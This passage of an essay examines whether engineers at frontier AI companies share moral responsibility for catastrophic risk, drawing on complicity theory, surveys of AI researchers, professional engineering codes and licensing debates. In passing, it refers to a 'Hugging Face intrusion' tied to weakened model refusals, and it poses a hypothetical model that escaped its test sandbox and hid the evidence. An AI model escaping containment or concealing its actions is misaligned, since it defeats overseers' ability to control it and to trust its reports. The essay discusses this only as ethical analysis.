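The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack, so one purchase can have far less than its proportional chance of changing anything. The same could be true of one person's work in a laboratory where everyone works the weekend to meet a launch date. Kagan's argument depends on people not knowing how close the threshold is, but insiders often have some idea.

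Even a small expected delay can matter when the stakes are very high. Suppose, again for illustration, that a year's delay would cut the danger by a tenth because safety researchers would use the time well. The expert panel's estimate for rapid progress implied about eight million expected deaths by 2030. A year's delay would then save about 820,000 lives on average, and the engineer's three-hour delay would save about 270. With Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, the three hours would save about 27,000.

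These figures depend heavily on the assumption that delay reduces the danger by a tenth. If nobody uses the time well, delay saves no one. If it lets a careless company take the lead, or postpones medicines that AI would have helped to find, it could cause deaths. The engineer's main uncertainty is whether delay helps, and that doesn't depend on how small her contribution is.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should count the difference a person makes as an important consideration, and that this consideration often dominates in choosing a career. A critic on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre suspected that this was why he gave so little weight to the harm that well-paid jobs can do. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had helped to popularise replaceability, later retreated from the idea in *‘Replaceability’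 isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It called the typical importance of replaceability highly uncertain and suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also pointed out that shooting someone is still wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them.

### Taking part in a wrong

The hitman example suggests that a person can do wrong without making anything worse. Kagan describes a machine that shocks its victim, with a thousand people each controlling one switch. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but together they cause terrible pain. Kagan adapted the case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Kagan wanted to explain such cases through the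 consequences of each act, but other philosophers have based responsibility on participation itself.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives the most developed argument that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, however little their own part changes the result. Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand aircraft took part and up to 25,000 people died. The city would have burned even if one crew had stayed at home, so if we count only the difference each person made, almost every airman can say that he killed nobody. Kutz still holds the airmen accountable for the bombing, because they intended to help bomb the city.

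The AI engineer likewise intends to help train the model. She can object that the airmen meant to destroy a city, whereas nobody at her company intends a catastrophe. But she may already be taking part in a different wrong. If her company is exposing everyone on Earth to a serious risk without their consent, it is doing so whether or not a catastrophe ever happens, and its staff are knowingly helping. On Kutz's approach, it then makes little difference that her absence would delay the company by only three hours.

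Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the company makes the world safer overall, will deny that its engineers are taking part in a wrong. An engineer therefore can't use Kutz's principle to decide whether to work at an AI company until she has judged whether the company is doing wrong.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people who plan a wrong together are joint wrongdoers, while those who help them are complicit to varying degrees. How much blame helpers deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they helped, how central their help was, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. On this account, helpers can be complicit even if the wrong would have happened without them. It can be enough that the wrong might have depended on their help if things had gone a little differently. For example, a supplier can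 be complicit even if a competitor was ready to step in, because the competitor might not have been.

If training frontier models is wrong, the chief executive who sets the schedule is one of the wrongdoers, and a pre-training researcher is a close and central helper. An engineer who keeps the computing clusters running contributes less directly, though the company may depend on her just as much. A cook in the staff canteen also helps, but so indirectly that it would be silly to blame them. An evaluator who tests the model for dangerous abilities is harder to place because her purpose is to prevent harm, but her work may help the company release the model.

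Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, which helped the killers keep power. Leaving would have punished hungry people who had done nothing wrong. Aid workers who stayed could be complicit and still be doing the best thing available, but they had a reason to limit how much their work helped the killers.

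In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the AI company he was about to join. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic could play an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He took the job because he wanted to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His best guess is that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he doesn't regard that as decisive. He thinks it would be acceptable to work there if his own presence does good, even if the company is harmful overall.

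Kutz's reasoning counts against that last step. A person's good effects may justify taking part, but the person is still participating. Carlsmith does recognise several drawbacks of taking part. He worries that his presence will signal more approval of the company than he feels, which is one reason he published his disagreements with it.

Participation can also matter for reasons of fairness. Notes on Glover from Pomona College (2019) argue that it can be unfair not to do your part even when doing it would change nothing. If some researchers give up good salaries to keep a shared commitment to restraint, a colleague who benefits from their restraint without sharing in it treats them unfairly, even if the colleague's work adds almost nothing to the danger.

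### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to ask of each person what they contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the mistake. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that either lets every individual off or condemns the clerks along with the ministers.

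Thompson's method works quite well for the Hugging Face intrusion. The people who designed the training rewards, those who weakened the models' refusals, and those who let the evaluation continue in June made different choices with different information. Several of them can be responsible without any one being solely responsible.

For harms that come in degrees, Glover defended something close to dividing responsibility among the people who jointly cause them. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

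Kagan objects to dividing up results in this way when we are deciding what to do. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, but four of them would have been enough. If we credit each of them with five lives, the fifth person can claim to have done better by helping them than by saving one other person who would otherwise have died, even though the fifth person's help saved nobody.

Dividing blame by the number of people involved has another odd result, because a company could halve everyone's guilt by doubling its staff. If a group splits a fixed sum of compensation, each member pays less as the group grows. Blame does not shrink this way, and when ten people beat up a stranger, each is as guilty as if there had been five. At an AI company, the chief executive would still deserve more blame for a catastrophe than a new engineer, having more control and usually more information, but the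 engineer's blame would not shrink because she had a thousand colleagues.

The same problem arises for duties to prevent harm. Kagan points out that even if a group has a duty to act differently, no single member is the group, and it is unclear what duty each member has as a result. An engineer can't carry out a duty to stop a training run that she and her colleagues could only stop together. But she can find out whether they would act with her, and the table above suggests why this is worth doing.

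### Four excuses

Companies argue that if they don't build a technology, a worse competitor will, and employees argue the same about whoever would take their job. The company's argument is good if the rival would get there anyway, the company's entry doesn't make the rival hurry, and the company is more careful and will stay careful when care becomes expensive. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic adds somewhat to the race and shortens the time available. He still feels worse about an AI industry without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

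All the companies can make this argument about one another, and they can't all be the most careful. If five companies each join the race to stop the other four from winning, the result is a five-way race. The argument is more believable from a company that has said what would make it stop. In an interview quoted in the discussion below Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that if he ran an AI company and had an AI that could cause unlimited harm, he would stop building if he saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If he merely suspected it, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. This is reasonable, but it makes his decision in uncertain cases depend on what his competitors are likely to do.

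For an individual, the argument depends on what she does in the job. If an engineer takes a post that a careless person would otherwise have filled, and then does exactly what that person would have done, she has made no difference.

"I work on safety" is a better excuse, since a safety researcher may be reducing the danger that worries her. But safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, grew partly out of safety research and helped to turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Defenders of this research reply that companies would soon have found the method anyway, which is the replaceability argument. Critics add that safety work can reassure managers that it is fine to carry on.

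Suppose, as before, that a year's delay would cut a 10% risk by one percentage point. A day's delay would then cut it by about 0.003 percentage points, so a safety researcher whose discoveries speed the company up by a day has to reduce the risk by more than that to do any good overall. This may be achievable, but she should ask whether her project reduces the particular danger she fears. Carlsmith considers an objection of this kind to his own work on the principles that Claude should follow. The objection is that the worst disasters may come from models that ignore their principles, and writing better principles would not do much to prevent those disasters.

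Replaceability applies to good work as well as harmful work. If dozens of other people want the same safety job, taking it may add little, and an engineer who says that someone else would have done the harm should admit that the same may be true of the good. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too large a proportion of the people who worry about AI safety. Money also makes it harder to judge one's own usefulness. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, but acknowledges that they could bias him against decisions that would cost the company money. 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that jobs at these companies can do a great deal to reduce catastrophic risk, but that people should probably avoid some of them because they could do substantial harm.

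The probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, but not knowing how likely a danger is differs from not knowing that it exists. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers are responsible for uses of their systems that they could reasonably foresee, whatever they intended. They imagine an evil machine that kills a stranger if someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A person who has never heard of the machine is not to blame for the death. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame if they refuse to think about where it will land.

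Trusilo and Danks were writing about civilian AI in armed conflict, which is easy to foresee because it is already happening. Extinction is much more speculative, but being unsure about it does not give an engineer much of an excuse. If she gives equal weight to an estimate of zero and an estimate of 10%, she should act as if the risk were about 5%. Trusilo and Danks also think that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps to make the foreseeable harm less likely, such as testing systems for dangerous abilities and monitoring how people use them.

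Researchers and engineers share responsibility for training and releasing a model even when their manager makes the decision. The manager bears more of it, but decides on the basis of what staff say. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, notes that the people who choose to deploy an AI system usually can't assess its assumptions and algorithms, so those who can assess them have a duty to be clear and honest about them. Dent was writing about government agencies and other customers, but a chief executive who never reads the logs is in much the same position.

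Thompson rejected advisers' excuse that only the person who took their advice is responsible. An adviser who can foresee how a superior will use the advice shares responsibility for the result. This gives engineers a fairly limited duty. They are to blame if they saw a warning sign and left it out of their report, but not for decisions that their managers hid from them or warnings that their managers ignored.

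## What AI researchers say about their own responsibility

Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure how dangerous they think AI is. Few cover whether researchers think it is their job to deal with the danger, or what they have done about it. A researcher can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, think governments should deal with it, and keep working as before, so the answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others.

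### Do researchers think the danger is real?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them replied, about 15% of those with working email addresses (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 respondents to this wording, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

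AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Their median answer to the extinction question was 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

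The median estimate doubled in 14 months, but this probably overstates the change in opinion. People guessing a probability tend to pick round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The average rose by only two points. The response rate was also lower than in 2023, which may have changed the mix of respondents.

These figures are much higher than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, mainly because the questions differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a third kind of question, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and each rated only the risks they knew about. The highest estimate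 of catastrophe was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power | None | Median 10%, average 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Harm such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Average 21.5% with no new safeguards, 12% with practical ones |
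| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2030 | Median 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress |

A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Quoting one of these percentages without its definition can make AI researchers seem either very worried or unconcerned.

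Researchers who give a 10% chance of extinction do not necessarily worry about it most. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers, and more than 4,000 answered. The team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues believe the survey is the largest of its kind (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The team asked respondents an open question about what worried them most. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential threat was not their main concern.

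This does not contradict the AI Impacts findings, because a researcher may think extinction is possible but find fraud or surveillance more pressing. The experts on the Delphi panel also differed in their main concerns. When each expert chose three risks, only 27% of them picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

AI Impacts and the UCL team did their fieldwork long before the Hugging Face intrusion. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers after it, between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in how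 people would use it. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random.

### Whose job do they think it is?

The Delphi study comes closest to answering this. Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of experts to rate who was responsible for dealing with each of 24 risks, but the experts could not choose individual researchers. They rated seven kinds of actor, defined by their role in the industry or in society: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, companies that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and other people whom AI affects. The study defines a general-purpose developer as an "entity that creates general-purpose foundation models", which covers OpenAI as a company but does not address its engineers individually.

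The panel's median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for most risks. The public usually got 2 or 3, although the panel thought it among the most vulnerable groups.

Some of the experts' reasons would also apply to individuals within a company. One expert held developers primarily responsible because "they decide the model design, structure, critical parameters". Particular employees make those decisions. Another thought it wrong to assign responsibility to the public because people affected by AI "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". By that reasoning, a research director has more responsibility than a new engineer.

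Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to address the risk and contribution to the harm, and they acknowledge that their rating scale didn't separate these. This matters for individuals, because a safety researcher who can reduce a risk but contributes very little to it could get the same score as a pre-training researcher who contributes a lot but has no special skill in making models safe.

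Only nine of the panel's experts, or 4% of those who gave their type of employer, worked at frontier AI companies, while 102 worked at universities. So the result mostly shows what outsiders think the companies are responsible for, and it is easier to assign responsibility to someone else. Saeri and colleagues also warn that responsibility shared among many actors can end up with none of them, which is Thompson's problem of many hands again, with whole organisations in place of officials.

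Researchers' views on how fast AI should be developed don't show who they think should set that pace. In the UCL survey, four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). In October 2026, almost 40% of the Cybernews sample wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. Writing about what appears to be the same survey, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. The two figures are compatible if more than a tenth wanted it stopped.

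Among the UCL respondents, 51% also agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), while 24% disagreed. The question set no date, so those who agreed may not expect it soon. But someone who thinks a result is inevitable can easily decide that their own choices don't affect it. It would be useful to know whether the researchers who call it inevitable also feel less responsible for it.

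### What do they do about it?

The best evidence on whether engineers act on their ethical concerns comes from software engineering in general. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 more. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many engineers knew what troubled them but could do little about it, because they feared for their own position or because their employer's incentives discouraged it. Even relatively powerful engineers often failed to resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need collective power to fix ethical problems as well as training to spot them.

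Most of these people did not build frontier AI, and the sample is too small to show how common their experience is. Leading AI researchers may find it easier to object because rivals would quickly hire them, or harder because they own shares that could be worth a lot of money.

Interviews with staff of frontier companies are vivid but not representative. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.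 Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

Nanda and Ladish both connect their beliefs to their actions, a connection the percentages above cannot measure. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. That puts the duty on companies, as the Delphi panel did.

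Public acts such as signing *Pacing the Frontier* are firmer evidence than opinions, but they reveal little about what people do in private. A gap between opinion and behaviour is not always hypocrisy, since a university researcher who works on medical images can want OpenAI to slow down without having any reason to slow down her own work.

### Who answers, and what they feel able to say

When nine out of ten people ignore a survey, those who reply may not be typical of the whole group. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). She suspected that junior people and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. She also thought the survey should have covered the leading AI ethics conferences.

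Researchers who fear extinction may be more likely than others to answer surveys about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, considered this possibility in a discussion of the 2023 results under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If these researchers were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the share of all researchers who put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more would be about 20%, compared with about 40% of those who replied. He thought a threefold difference was implausibly large because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

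The same correction applies to the December 2024 round. If worried researchers were 26% of the profession, and 20% of them replied but only 6.6% of the others did, the overall response rate would be about 10%, as AI Impacts found, and 51% of the replies would come from worried researchers. So a strong response bias could make a minority look like a majority, but the bias would have to be much stronger for serious concern to be rare in the profession.

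Self-selection can be extreme in surveys of other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, giving an average estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and AI had improved since the researchers' survey, which may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are also an unusual group.

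The AI Impacts sample probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. This evidence doesn't show whether a typical infrastructure engineer at OpenAI worries more or less than a typical professor. An anonymous survey could check claims like Samuel Marks's that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried.

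Employees may also adjust what they say to suit their employer. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade that people were right to be suspicious of her, since DeepMind pays her. It is unclear which way this would bias employees, who might play down the danger to protect the company or play it up because a company that makes dangerously powerful AI sounds like a good investment. People who speak on camera under their own names also take more risk than people who answer a survey anonymously.

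The wording of a question can also shift the answers, sometimes by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2098, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Answers about extinction have varied less with wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question in 2023 produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%.

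No large published survey seems to have asked staff at frontier companies the questions that bear most directly on their own responsibility. How likely would a catastrophe have to be before they refused a task? Have they ever raised a concern, and did anyone act on it? Do they know how to report a danger inside the company, and would they trust the people who received the report? An outside organisation would have to run the survey and guarantee anonymity, because few people will tell their employer that they don't trust it. If it surveyed the same people a year later, it could find out whether those who said they would refuse a task had done so.

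## What professional codes and oaths require

An AI researcher who is worried about a model can consult the codes of ethics published by engineering and computing societies, which cover what members should do about a danger at work. Several people have also written oaths for scientists or AI practitioners. The codes are quite demanding, but few people who build frontier AI would suffer any penalty for breaking them.

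### Three codes and one unsafe model

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) mainly represents licensed engineers in the United States, such as those who design buildings and bridges. The IEEE is a worldwide society for electrical and electronic engineers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is its counterpart for computing. All three put the safety or good of the public first, but their rules differ on what a member should do after seeing a danger.

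| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty to report begins | When someone overrules the engineer and this endangers life or property | When a member knows of something that might endanger the public | At any sign of a risk that might cause harm |
| Whom to tell | The employer or client, and any other appropriate authority | Not specified | Leaders, then possibly others if leaders do not act |
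| Confidential information | Engineers may reveal it if the law or the code authorises or requires this | No rule | Members may give evidence of violations to appropriate authorities |
| Refusing work | Engineers must withdraw if the employer insists on plans that breach engineering standards | No rule | The member's own ethical judgement is the final guide |

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company believes a model is unsafe to release. In tests it has sometimes escaped from its sandbox and hidden the evidence. She has told her manager, who disagrees, and the release is a week away.

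Because her manager has overruled her, the NSPE code also requires her to notify "such other authority as may be appropriate". A confidentiality agreement would not excuse her. In one case, an engineer found safety violations but told no third party because of such an agreement, and NSPE's ethics board decided that his silence was unethical.

An engineer who discovers that a block of flats is unsafe can call the city's building department, but it is much less clear which authority an AI engineer could call to stop the release of a model. The NSPE rule on withdrawing from a project is also hard for her to apply, because it depends on "applicable engineering standards" and there is no agreed standard for containing a frontier model.

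IEEE members promise to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, so a member who sees such a danger in test results should speak up immediately. If she only sends her manager a memo, she could argue that this is enough, because the code does not specify who should receive the disclosure. Members also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations, which would bind her manager if he also belonged to the IEEE.

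The ACM's 2018 code fits her case best. Under it, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing about a risk, but members should first assess the evidence carefully because misguided reports can also do harm. Members must also take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess those risks often as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. This rule applies well to a frontier model, though the company could claim to comply by promising to keep testing after release. Members may disclose confidential evidence only to appropriate authorities, so she could defend a report to a regulator more easily than an interview with a newspaper.

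None of the three codes sets a probability at which these duties begin. Read literally, the IEEE's "might endanger" covers every frontier model whose makers think it has even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. A researcher who reported every such model would soon be ignored, so she still has to judge which dangers are serious enough to report.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The ACM treats a violation of its code as inconsistent with membership, which does not affect a researcher who never joined. Engineers who design buildings, however, need a licence from the state, and a state board can take it away.

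On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The original design hung both walkways from the roof on the same steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which roughly doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in day-to-day charge, approved the change and assured the architects it was safe without doing the calculations. Jack Gillum, the head of his firm, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings without making sure anyone had reviewed the crucial one. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) cites an estimate that the connections in the original drawings could carry only 60% of the load the local building code required.

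Missouri's licensing board brought a complaint in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, and the board revoked their licences and their firm's certificate. ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter* dates this to 1986. The engineers appealed and lost in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988).

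Gillum argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. The court answered that by sealing the drawings he had accepted responsibility for every connection, whether or not he had designed it. According to Rechtien, the court also held that the board did not have to prove that a particular error caused the collapse, and that the care an engineer owes rises in proportion to the harm a bad design could do. The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, and the court treated the failure to make that check as evidence of negligence.

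Paul Munger, who chaired the licensing board, later said that responsibility at the Hyatt had been delegated "but not really picked up". This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and the seal addresses it in practice by making clear before construction which engineer will be responsible for the whole structure. Frontier models have no equivalent seal, and neither do tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

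The engineers' professional society was more lenient than the state. According to an account quoted in US Deadly Events' *1981 — July 17, Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse, Kansas City, MO*, its conduct committee voted to recommend expelling the engineer whose seal was on the drawings, but its board decided that he was only vicariously responsible and suspended him for three years.

### Software engineers mostly work without licences

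American states have had little success in extending this system to software. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams, introduced one for software engineers. According to NCEES, 81 candidates took it over five sittings. NSPE (2018) reported that only 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. Florida's licensing board (FBPE) announced in *NCEES Ending Software Engineering Discipline Exam* that the exam would end in April 2019.

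Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, pointed out that people are unlikely to take an exam if licensing boards do not regulate their profession. A software engineer could spend months preparing and gain no rights beyond those of her unlicensed colleagues. The exam's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether compulsory licensing would work.

Software engineers are not the only engineers who usually work without a licence. Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers on the company's own products, so people who design cars, aircraft and rockets usually don't need one either. Licensing is normal for engineers who offer their services to the public, as those in the Hyatt case did. Frontier AI researchers do not offer their services in this way.

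### Oaths for scientists and AI practitioners

In *Science* in 1999, Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, called for young scientists to take an oath when they graduate. He favoured a pledge that American students in the Pugwash movement had written, and reported that thousands of students had already signed it. They promised to work for a better world, to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". That last promise is limited to intended harm, so it would have applied to a bomb designer but barely applies to an AI engineer who means no harm.

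Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an oath for AI practitioners in 2018, after two Microsoft executives suggested the idea. He adapted it from a modern version of the Hippocratic oath. Those who swear it promise to take care in matters of life and death, protect privacy, prevent harm whenever they can, and not "play at God" or let their technology do so. There seems to be no public record of who has sworn it.

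The most developed recent attempt at an oath for the field is the Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) produced the first version at a workshop of invited scholars. Lyndon Drake, a theologian and former banker who led the work, calls it a compass for innovation and not a brake. According to El País' *El reverendo que quiere poner límites a la IA* (2026), it is a voluntary commitment to put the common good before technical efficiency and to limit uses of AI that increase inequality or erode human dignity.

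The oath's preamble is an open letter whose signatories affirm the worth of every human being and hold that AI systems, however intelligent, are not our moral equals. A May 2026 copy of OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* listed 97 confirmed signatories, but they had signed only the letter. The public draft in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* left any formal way of professing the oath for later.

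Other texts with similar names have different purposes. *It's Not the AI* (Steffen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Ten Commandments" for people who use AI at home or at work, with advice such as limiting one's dependence on it.

Rotblat's and Etzioni's oaths would help the worried researcher less than the ACM code would. They commit her to good purposes but don't require her to tell anyone about the test results or refuse to work on the release. Two people could sincerely keep Etzioni's oath even if one resigned over a model and the other shipped it. An oath may still prompt someone to stop and think, or give them words to use when objecting. A public pledge can be more specific, for example by naming the conditions under which the signer will stop work.

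### Do codes and oaths change what people do?

The most direct test of a code of ethics in software found no effect on decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that the company was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM code and showed them a short version. All participants then decided what to do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the situations.

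One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. Based on the counts, 42 of the 105 professionals would have written similar software. Those who had seen the code of ethics were no less willing than those who had not (21 of 49, compared with 21 of 56).

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about responsibility to report a problem, 74% of those who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 62% of the others. The gap was about the same for students and professionals, but with so few people it could be due to chance. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do at an imaginary company, with nothing at stake. They cite several earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others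 that found no difference.

McNamara and colleagues' most hopeful result involved the Volkswagen scandal. None of the nineteen students who mentioned it would have written the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, but McNamara's team suggests that connecting a decision to a notorious case might work better than a list of principles. Only one of the professionals mentioned the scandal.

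Medicine has the longest experience with oaths, but there is little evidence about their effects. Nearly all American doctors have sworn one, but in a national survey that Ryan Antiel and colleagues published in 2011, only about a quarter said that it influenced their practice a lot. Doctors also answer to licensing boards and courts, so it is hard to attribute their good behaviour to the oath.

Since 2015 everyone who works for a Dutch bank has had to swear or promise, among other things, to put customers' interests first. A disciplinary body can fine people who break the accompanying rules or ban them from banking for up to three years. The oath's effect is hard to measure because it became compulsory for everyone, which left researchers no group of Dutch bankers without it to compare, and because banks were also tightening their rules after the financial crisis. The penalties make the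 scheme closer to a licence than to the oaths that Rotblat and Etzioni proposed.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025), is the fullest argument for licensing. She attributes AI's harms to engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She thinks governments lack the speed and expertise to fix this alone, and that lawsuits against technology companies have had little success. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical and ethical standards for each field and police its own members, which would take some control over design away from companies. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, reports that a Fordham law professor made a similar argument in October 2026 for an ethics code that would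 help developers resist pressure to put profit before safety.

Licensing would also weaken the excuse that someone else will do the work. If an unlicensed engineer refuses to approve an unsafe release, the company can ask another engineer. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature, the second engineer would risk her own licence by signing. A refusal would then delay the release and might prevent it.

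The strongest objection to licensing AI researchers and engineers is that there is no agreement on what good practice is. The Missouri board could judge Duncan because any competent structural engineer knows how to calculate the load on a steel connection. By Evan Hubinger's account, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so no exam could test whether a candidate knows how to do it. A board that wrote standards too early might require methods that turn out to be useless.

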